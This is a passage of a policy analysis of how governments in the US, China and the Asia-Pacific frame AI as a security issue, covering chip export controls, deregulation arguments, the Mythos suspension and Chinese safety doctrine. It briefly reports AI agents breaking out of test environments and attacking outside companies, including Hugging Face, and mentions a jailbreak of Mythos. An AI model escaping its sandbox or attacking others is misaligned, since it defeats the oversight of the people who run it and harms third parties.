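The clearest contrast is between the 2019 commission and Biden's order. Militarisation made up 10.67% of codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while regulation made up 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. The commission referred to China 696 times. Biden's order still treated AI as a security matter, because it listed national security among the things AI could damage, but its remedies were preventive. Militarisation was even more prominent in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and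 national security, at 43.7% of codings, whereas a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken contained no threat, no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the pattern mainly to agencies' mandates. Defence and security bodies look for adversaries because that is their job, while departments with administrative duties treat the same technology as something to test and report on. They also consider a political explanation, since most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence for it inconclusive. One of Trump's orders, on the use of AI in federal agencies, was closer to the language of risk.

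The study's method is useful, but it can't settle which explanation is right. Its corpus of 25 texts is small, its two outlets can't represent the American press, and nearly all the material predates 2025. The central comparison also rests on two documents that differ in date, president, author and purpose, and one of them came from a national security commission, which would be expected to focus on national security. The study also counts words without measuring each document's influence, even though a president's order directs government agencies and a commission can only advise.

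A better test would be to follow one department through several administrations. The Commerce Department promotes American trade, so under the mandate explanation we would expect it to use the language of risk and regulation. Yet under Biden it issued the most consequential threat-based measure in American AI policy.

### Export controls and a Manhattan Project for AI

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The aim, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, was to keep China from acquiring items that could help modernise its armed forces. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions. It expanded licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen.

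The Biden administration therefore used both framings at once, speaking of risk when it dealt with American developers and of national-security threats when it dealt with Chinese buyers.

Some advisers wanted to go beyond holding China back. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The programme would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar case for an American lead in a widely read essay that year. The commission's recommendation was not binding, but it shows that the national-security framing can make a state-led race to AGI a respectable proposal. A few years earlier, few people would have expected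 a congressional advisory body to propose one.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, Biden's government published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of model weights, the numbers needed to run a trained model. Trump's administration never enforced the rule, and a year later it loosened the older controls as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse to license certain chips for China with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a company may ship to China no more than half the volume of a chip that it sells for use in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

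On 16 November 2026 the bureau tightened the controls again to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they could not buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner of a foreign data centre whose chips were installed earlier must also apply for authorisation if it starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company.

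The same rule formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington thus tightened its controls on hardware while giving up a general control on models.

Security officials strongly influenced the November rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. But diplomacy and embarrassment also affected the timing. The bureau released the rule on the day Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping, and bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rushing to appear tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The administration loosened its controls in January and tightened them in November, though it called China the rival throughout. The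 national-security framing therefore explains why the controls exist much better than how strict they are at a given time.

### Vance's speech and the companies' submissions

In the United States, rivalry with China became an argument for fewer rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies, and he cautioned European allies against working with them. He told the audience that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

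The speech matched what the administration was doing at home. Trump had cancelled Biden's order in his first week, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. He ordered a new plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by the states, but it did not become law. Its supporters said the country would otherwise lose an arms race to China.

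AI companies used the same language when the government asked for comments on Trump's plan in early 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google also cited national security when it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Amazon wrote that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served the country's security. Anthropic endorsed the goal of maintaining American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment.

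Abiri treats these submissions as a single pattern. The commercial interest behind them is plain, since a company that would rather not comply with dozens of state laws gains a great deal if Congress believes those laws help Beijing. The tactic predates the current race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

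The companies also asked for closer involvement from the federal government. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly, and OpenAI wanted the government to share classified intelligence about threats. The security arguments in these submissions favoured federal security agencies over state legislatures. Abiri's account tends to conflate this with having no oversight.

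### Do weaker rules make a country safer?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Giving up oversight would be worthwhile only if the resulting lead lasted, regulation slowed developers considerably, and faster development made the country safer on balance. Abiri thinks none of these conditions holds.

On the lead, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. On the cost of rules, the argument is that clear law spares companies the paralysis of not knowing what they may be liable for, and that environmental standards pushed the car industry towards new technology. On security, Abiri looks at three periods:

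- In the near term, deregulation removes protections against cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation.
- In the medium term, it removes the testing of models and the screening of DNA orders, which help to keep biological weapons away from small groups.
- In the long term, a race to AGI pushes developers to release systems that nobody can control.

Each country that drops its safeguards also gives its rivals a reason to drop theirs, hence the title's echo of mutually assured destruction.

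The figures on the lead support the argument less than they appear to. If China is only months behind, a delay of a few months could erase the American lead, which gives officials who think the lead will be decisive more reason to refuse the delay. The comparison with cars is also loose, because a country can apply its emission standards to every car sold there, while an American testing law would not stop a Chinese developer from training a model for customers elsewhere. The security argument is much better, because a model that leaks or misbehaves can harm the country that built it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without help from a foreign rival.

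Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on military engineering to reach a similar conclusion in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. They start from the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Once society has accepted a threshold, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system stays below it in a particular use.

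According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers have borrowed the term "safety" from engineering without adopting a threshold for acceptable risk. A company may promise that its models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but it gives no number that an inspector could check. Legislators have not set a limit, so companies set their own and cite the race with China as a reason to accept more danger. Commercial models are then used in military systems, where an attacker who has tampered with the training data or the model's parameters could compromise the systems around them. The US Navy's chief information officer had described such models as "not recommended for operational use cases". Khlaaf and Myers West answer Vance's line about hand-wringing by arguing that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable.

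They put part of the blame on talk of existential risk, which in their view replaced ordinary engineering checks with speculation about what models might one day do. Later events have weakened this part of the argument. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies. But the point about thresholds still holds. A model may be very good at finding software flaws and still be too unpredictable to help choose a military target, and nobody has decided what error rate is acceptable.

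The administration's best reply came from Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council. Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need* reports that Hassett acknowledged the danger of rogue AI but thought "the far bigger risk" was that a malevolent actor would have better AI than the United States had to protect itself. This argument is strong in cybersecurity, where defenders need to find a flaw before attackers do. It supports staying ahead, but it doesn't justify leaving models untested. The central question is how much delay a given rule would cause, and neither side has shown that. Abiri relies heavily on research about environmental regulation, and the officials mostly asserted that any delay would be too long.

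### Claude Mythos and the turn to government review

Events in the spring of 2026 made it harder for the administration to keep its distance. In April Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for public release and gave access only to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) says that Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used computer systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

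This danger fitted the national-security framing far better than extinction did. Whatever officials believed about superintelligence, they could see that such a tool would be valuable to an American intelligence agency and harmful in the hands of a Chinese one. On 2 June Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on the release of frontier models. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) notes that these were Trump's first AI rules since he had cancelled Biden's order more than a year earlier.

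Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. A few days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

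The order followed a warning from Amazon. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and the company's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another account, in which officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. The government did not publish its letter, so outsiders had no good way to judge who was right.

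The department's legal basis was new. It cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated the use of a model as an export. Reddie explains that export controls fit awkwardly because they were designed for things that cross a border, and a frontier model stays on servers in the United States while people worldwide send it questions. Hoefer worries more about procedure. If the government acts by private letter, each order becomes a precedent, and the precedents can add up to a body of rules that nobody outside the government had a chance to comment on.

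The episode fits accounts of securitisation that emphasise routines more than speeches. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not have to persuade Congress that Fable 5 was a threat, because Congress had delegated the necessary power years earlier and an export office could use it within an afternoon.

Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in return, Anthropic promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later ones. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first, at the government's request,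 but cautioned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". In early August the administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release.

The timing is strong evidence that much of this was due to Mythos. Within three months of the model's appearance, a government that had campaigned against AI rules was deciding who could use the products of two leading developers. Anthropic's bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which was already under way, could instead explain the government's severity towards the company. In March the defence secretary had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it tried to limit what the armed forces could do with its models. But that dispute wouldn't explain why officials also asked OpenAI to hold back.

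The change was still limited. The review is voluntary, and The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that industry observers doubted it had much force. Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but officials showed that they could block a release without such a process.

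### How Trump, Johnson and Cruz answered the extinction warnings

The warnings of September 2026 began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". An employee who remained at Anthropic estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, said they agreed.

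Trump told reporters in Ireland the next day that "negative forces" were talking about things that would not happen. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September he wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax" and that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He also claimed that only China was pleased about what he called a "sick conspiracy" against AI.

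In the same series of posts, Trump boasted of the government's "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and said he had already stopped Anthropic from doing harm. He objected to new laws and to the claim that AI itself was the enemy, but he was not defending the companies' freedom from the state. He wanted to keep the kind of discretion his commerce secretary had used in June.

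Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was calmer. He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer and proposed that Congress meet their executives. But he said that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", which would be "a threat to every single American". Johnson was invoking a threat to the whole nation to argue against emergency measures, though politicians usually do so to justify them.

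Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called AI a "catastrophic risk" and said he had found Coxon's posts extremely worrying, according to Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea*, a Romanian report that cites *The Guardian*. But he also said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. According to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, Cruz said the United States was about six months ahead. If the government shut down the American industry, he argued, China would catch up in that time and pull away, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves.

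That is a serious objection to a shutdown by one country, but it has little bearing on the joint, verified slowdown that Amodei had proposed, and it is not an argument against compulsory testing. Cruz also exaggerated when he claimed that the Chinese were putting no safety limits on AI, since China requires security assessments for public generative AI services. His conduct was more moderate than the remark about robots. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists him as working on a revived AI safety bill with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

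David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the companies should "go ahead" and slow down without asking permission if their unreleased models were that frightening. He suspected that they were really worried about lawsuits. Any company can pause by itself, but Amodei had asked for help with a joint slowdown.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers broke with the president and said they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), and Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session of Congress. Democrats also framed AI as a national-security issue. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, cyberattacks on American infrastructure and China's access to advanced chips.

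Several bills were already before the House, but none was close to passing when members left to campaign for the November elections. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Frontier Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would require audits of large developers and allow the commerce secretary to suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lutnick had improvised a similar power from export law in June. The Frontier Act would write that power into statute and extend it to dangers that don't involve foreigners.

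## What do Chinese leaders mean by AI security?

China's security assessments of generative AI services mostly check that a service will not produce politically sensitive content (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*). Officials use the word *anquan* for preventing such content, protecting power grids from hackers, and keeping advanced AI under human control.

### One word and a very broad doctrine

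The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) points out that it covers national security as well as software working properly and users not being harmed. Xi Jinping told an internet conference in 2015 that "security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security". Translators have to decide each time how to put the word in English. In the official English text of Xi's July 2026 speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, AI should be "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

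Chinese leaders define security broadly. In 2014 Xi introduced the doctrine of comprehensive national security, which covers military security and many other kinds. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) lists political, cultural, social, territorial and technological security among them, as well as security in the deep sea and the polar regions. Political security comes first, and it means above all keeping the Communist Party in power.

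When Chinese leaders talk about *anquan* (security), they can be referring to several very different AI problems at once. Under Xi's doctrine, a Chinese company's chatbot would raise four security problems if it criticised the Party, put thousands of clerks out of work, ran on American chips and could help a hacker break into a power station. Officials in Washington would probably treat only the last two as security problems.

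Bartley notes that some observers call this the "securitisation of everything". This broad usage fits poorly with securitisation theory, according to which security language lifts an issue out of ordinary politics. If nearly every policy already has a security side, an official who calls AI a security matter may be saying nothing unusual. The dangers a Chinese document lists and the measures that follow are a better guide to its meaning than the word "security".

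Official Chinese statements don't always make clear which AI dangers they mean. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting where leaders set out economic and social plans, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision placed this goal among major public-safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, according to Singer and colleagues, so its drafters may have had very large dangers in mind. But the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in *People's Daily* that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology".

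"Controllable", which often accompanies *anquan*, is also imprecise. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the term may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

### Security as a call to work

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, applied the Copenhagen School's theory to Chinese AI policy. Zeng argued that the central government was securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The message drew strength from old anxieties about China's technology, the regime's worries about its own security and growing tension with other great powers.

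China's leaders rarely need a parliament's permission to act, but a plan for national leadership in AI achieves little unless city officials build data centres, companies hire researchers and students choose to study the subject. Zeng's argument therefore supports Vuori, who replied to the theory's critics that it can apply outside democracies if scholars look for the right audience.

Bartley's account of local politics shows why Beijing might have felt the need for closer control. Under the 2017 national AI plan, local governments were to build AI industries and industrial parks. They did, but cared more about growth than about the centre's goals for defence and global competition. In semiconductors, the government had aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put the figure at about 30 per cent. Beijing took closer control from 2022, and American export bans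 pushed it further in that direction. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries. In January 2026 he again warned provinces about spending, after earlier enthusiasm had left data centres with idle computing power, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026).

Local officials responded to the campaign, but it is hard to say how much the security language influenced them. An AI park also brings investment and may help an official win promotion, so many would probably have built one without the security language.

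Zeng also warned that securitisation could backfire by making policy inward-looking and techno-nationalist, which would hurt both the industry and China's hopes of leading it. Bartley is more optimistic and thinks the early results show the approach is working. For several years events supported Bartley's view, because the industry was very outward-looking. Chinese companies published the weights of their models, and developers around the world built on them. Zeng's warning became more relevant in 2026, when officials began to ask whether the best of those models should be so freely available abroad.

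### ChatGPT as a double threat

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, alarmed Beijing for two reasons. China seemed to be losing ground to the United States in technological and strategic competition. ChatGPT also threatened ideological and regime security, because a chatbot can give millions of people answers about history and politics that no censor has approved.

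These two worries call for different policies. Catching up requires companies to experiment quickly, but control over ideas requires them to check what their systems produce. The government tried to do both in its 2023 rules on generative AI. The draft was restrictive, but the final version, published that July, gave equal weight to development and security. Singer and colleagues link the change to a wish to revive the economy after the Covid-19 lockdowns.

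In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that since 2017 the balance between control and growth has shifted repeatedly as leaders' views of China's technological strength and economic position have changed. If Singer and Sheehan are right, we would expect stricter rules once Chinese models approach the frontier and leaders feel confident about the economy.

Zeng describes what followed as a security dilemma. China regulated generative AI at home and promoted its own developers, and DeepSeek's success then caused the same kind of anxiety in Washington that ChatGPT had caused in Beijing. Zeng's separate study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), found considerable Chinese admiration for American leadership and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. This fits poorly with the American image of a China bent on military dominance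 through AI, although China's 2017 national plan did aim to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation.

### How catastrophic risk entered official language

Concern about catastrophic AI risk in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It reached policy in 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council, chaired the body that wrote them. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Andrew Yao, a convener of the red-lines dialogues, compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

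Technical guidance followed in September 2024, when TC260, the national committee for information-security standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It covered familiar problems such as biased output and data leaks, and also the possibility that AI might one day try to escape human control. A September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that TC260's guidelines do not bind companies. Work on a general AI law has given way to more pressing economic problems.

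In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. In its founding text, the association proposed red lines and "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version is slightly weaker because it mentions early warning about such systems but not thresholds.

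The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. Some CnAISDA members test models for content the government dislikes and for dangerous abilities such as giving advice on chemical weapons, but the association itself does not. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses them, which Singer and colleagues think may be an effort to suit each audience.

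Senior leaders also showed signs of interest. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. These were a domestic version of the commitments companies had made at Seoul.

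Xi went further in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati writes that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control (*shikong*) of AI specifically, though he had warned about future technologies in general that January. Another DigiChina contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, points out that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, if at all.

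Xi's meaning is still uncertain. He distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, which could mean he is worried about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before, suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share safety researchers' concern about a superintelligent system with its own goals.

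### What China offers other countries

In the same passage of the speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He did not name the United States, but his listeners would have understood that he meant it. American restrictions on high-end chips had troubled Chinese planners since 2015, when Washington stopped Intel and other companies from supplying China's supercomputing laboratories. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, one practical goal of China's AI diplomacy is to escape such constraints.

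Much of that diplomacy is about who gets to use AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 set out China's position just before the Bletchley summit. China then sponsored a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. An official plan from July 2025, reproduced in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good that benefits mankind". The scientists at Venice had used a similar phrase for AI *safety*, but China's plan applies it to the technology itself, which implies that a country withholding AI from others is withholding a public good.

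The largest project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. It was established in Shanghai a year later with 29 member countries, according to *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and said China would enable 30 countries to use an AI system for weather warnings. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke after him. They and the UN secretary-general talked mostly about equal access and development, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

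China also offers governments freedom to run AI as they see fit. Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and the cyberspace regulator's proposal on governing AI agents has a section on respecting diverse models of governance. A government that dislikes Western advice on human rights, or fears dependence on American companies, may value this freedom more than the training places. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts how far Beijing's tolerance would extend. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data and minority languages. Beijing is unlikely to welcome that cultural independence.

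The offer does not include slowing AI development. In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove bottlenecks. In Shanghai he compared AI to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The largest Chinese models at the time had somewhat more than 2 trillion.

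### The draft export controls of October 2026

Three months after Xi criticised others for overstretching national security, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) lists six proposed bans and 17 proposed licensing requirements for the AI technologies.

| Proposed treatment | Examples |
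|---|---|
| Ban | AI that writes and alters malicious code; models trained on the state's most sensitive "core data"; agents built for defence or critical infrastructure |
| Licence | Weights, source code and training methods of the most advanced models; some chip designs; AI-assisted searches for software flaws |
| Automatic licence | Open-source release; use on a Chinese company's own servers abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
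| No control | Technology already made public; access through apps, websites and programming interfaces |

A model counts as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The first threshold also appeared in Biden's 2023 executive order. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October, because Chinese companies are short of computing power, but that four had passed the second.

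China's commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry as saying that malicious code and similar technologies could threaten "national security and the shared security of humanity" if the wrong people acquired them. The ministry thus justified a single list of controls as protecting both the state and humanity.

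Some of the list fits that explanation. A tool that writes malicious code is dangerous to everyone, and a ban on exporting it is easy to defend. Other items, including memory-chip designs, technology for China's minority languages and 12 solar technologies, have little to do with human control of AI. The ministry justified the solar items by pointing to the use of solar power in defence and space. The list rests on a fairly broad idea of national security, even though the Chinese government had just asked others not to stretch the concept.

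The treatment of open-source models suggests that officials want to keep valuable know-how from particular foreign buyers while Chinese models continue to spread. A company would need an ordinary licence to sell the weights of an advanced model to one foreign customer, but could get a licence automatically to give the same weights to the whole world. If officials mainly feared misuse or loss of control, they would have more reason to restrict the open release, since nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. ChinaTalk also sees the rules for frontier models and chips mainly as protection of intellectual property, and reports that Xi has treated such protection as part of national security since at least 2020.

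The draft would also make it harder for Chinese companies to leave China. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft rules, a similar sale would need an export licence.

Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the use of their products abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Zeng predicted something similar in 2021. The damage looks small so far. The list was still a draft in mid-November, although companies have had to register relevant exports since 16 October. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cited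 a state broadcaster's social media account.

### Concern or influence?

One reading of this record is that Chinese leaders have come to believe AI poses a shared danger. Their scientific advisers were worried years before anyone in Beijing could gain much from saying so. Party meetings and ministries have repeated the warnings to Chinese officials and companies, which does nothing for China's image abroad. The Party also has selfish reasons to be afraid. Singer and colleagues suggest that leaders may worry more about an accident in a Chinese laboratory than about foreign products already blocked by the country's internet controls. Chinese laboratories now build models capable enough to make such an accident plausible.

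The other reading is that Chinese leaders talk about safety to gain influence and put pressure on American controls. CnAISDA was built to speak to foreigners, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed it mainly to gain a part in global discussions. Lu observes that leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences they care about safety now that Chinese models compete for foreign customers, while China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. The commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports for cooperation among WAICO members, which gives countries a material reason to join. Outside analysts also saw the October draft as a bargaining tool. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), took it as a sign that the trade truce with Washington was fragile.

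There is strong evidence that the scientists' concern about AI security is sincere, and moderate evidence that the leadership's is. The evidence is stronger for concern about misuse, such as cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure, than for concern that a superintelligent system might pursue goals of its own. A domestic measure that required some sacrifice would be more convincing than another speech. For example, regulators could hold back a leading Chinese model because it failed a test for dangerous abilities. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter testing before release, but Beijing has not yet visibly made that kind of sacrifice.

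The two motives are also harder to separate in China than elsewhere. Under comprehensive national security, dependence on American chips is a security problem, as are cyberattacks and runaway AI. Because chip controls and AI safety are both matters of *anquan* in Chinese, a Chinese diplomat may bring up chip controls in a conversation about AI safety, and an American counterpart may think the diplomat is changing the subject.

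## How do other Asia-Pacific governments frame AI?

In other Asia-Pacific countries, as in China, security means much more than defence against a rival state. Most Asia-Pacific governments trade heavily with China, several rely on the United States for protection, and nearly all of them use technology from both. Their AI policies try to protect people from what AI systems might do and to preserve their countries' access to foreign chips and models.

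### Why Southeast Asian security includes the economy

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1967. Most of these governments had recently faced insurgents, separatists or ethnic riots. Their leaders believed that poverty made such conflicts worse, so they treated economic growth as a form of defence. Indonesia's President Suharto called this "national resilience". Singapore's "Total Defence" policy has covered economic and social defence as well as military defence since 1984, and Singapore added digital defence in 2019. The Asian financial crisis seemed to confirm the leaders' view in 1998, when economic collapse and riots ended Suharto's three decades in power without any foreign attack.

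Governments can also abuse this idea of security. Suharto's government treated critics and labour organisers as threats to stability, and a government today could call an unwelcome news report dangerous disinformation.

American officials usually start with what China could do with a new AI capability, while Southeast Asian officials often worry more about how US-China competition will affect their own economies. For Washington, for example, the American chip rule of November 2026 closes a route by which Chinese companies rent computing power. For Malaysia, where imports of advanced chips now need an American licence, the rule gives American officials influence over data centres the government is relying on for growth.

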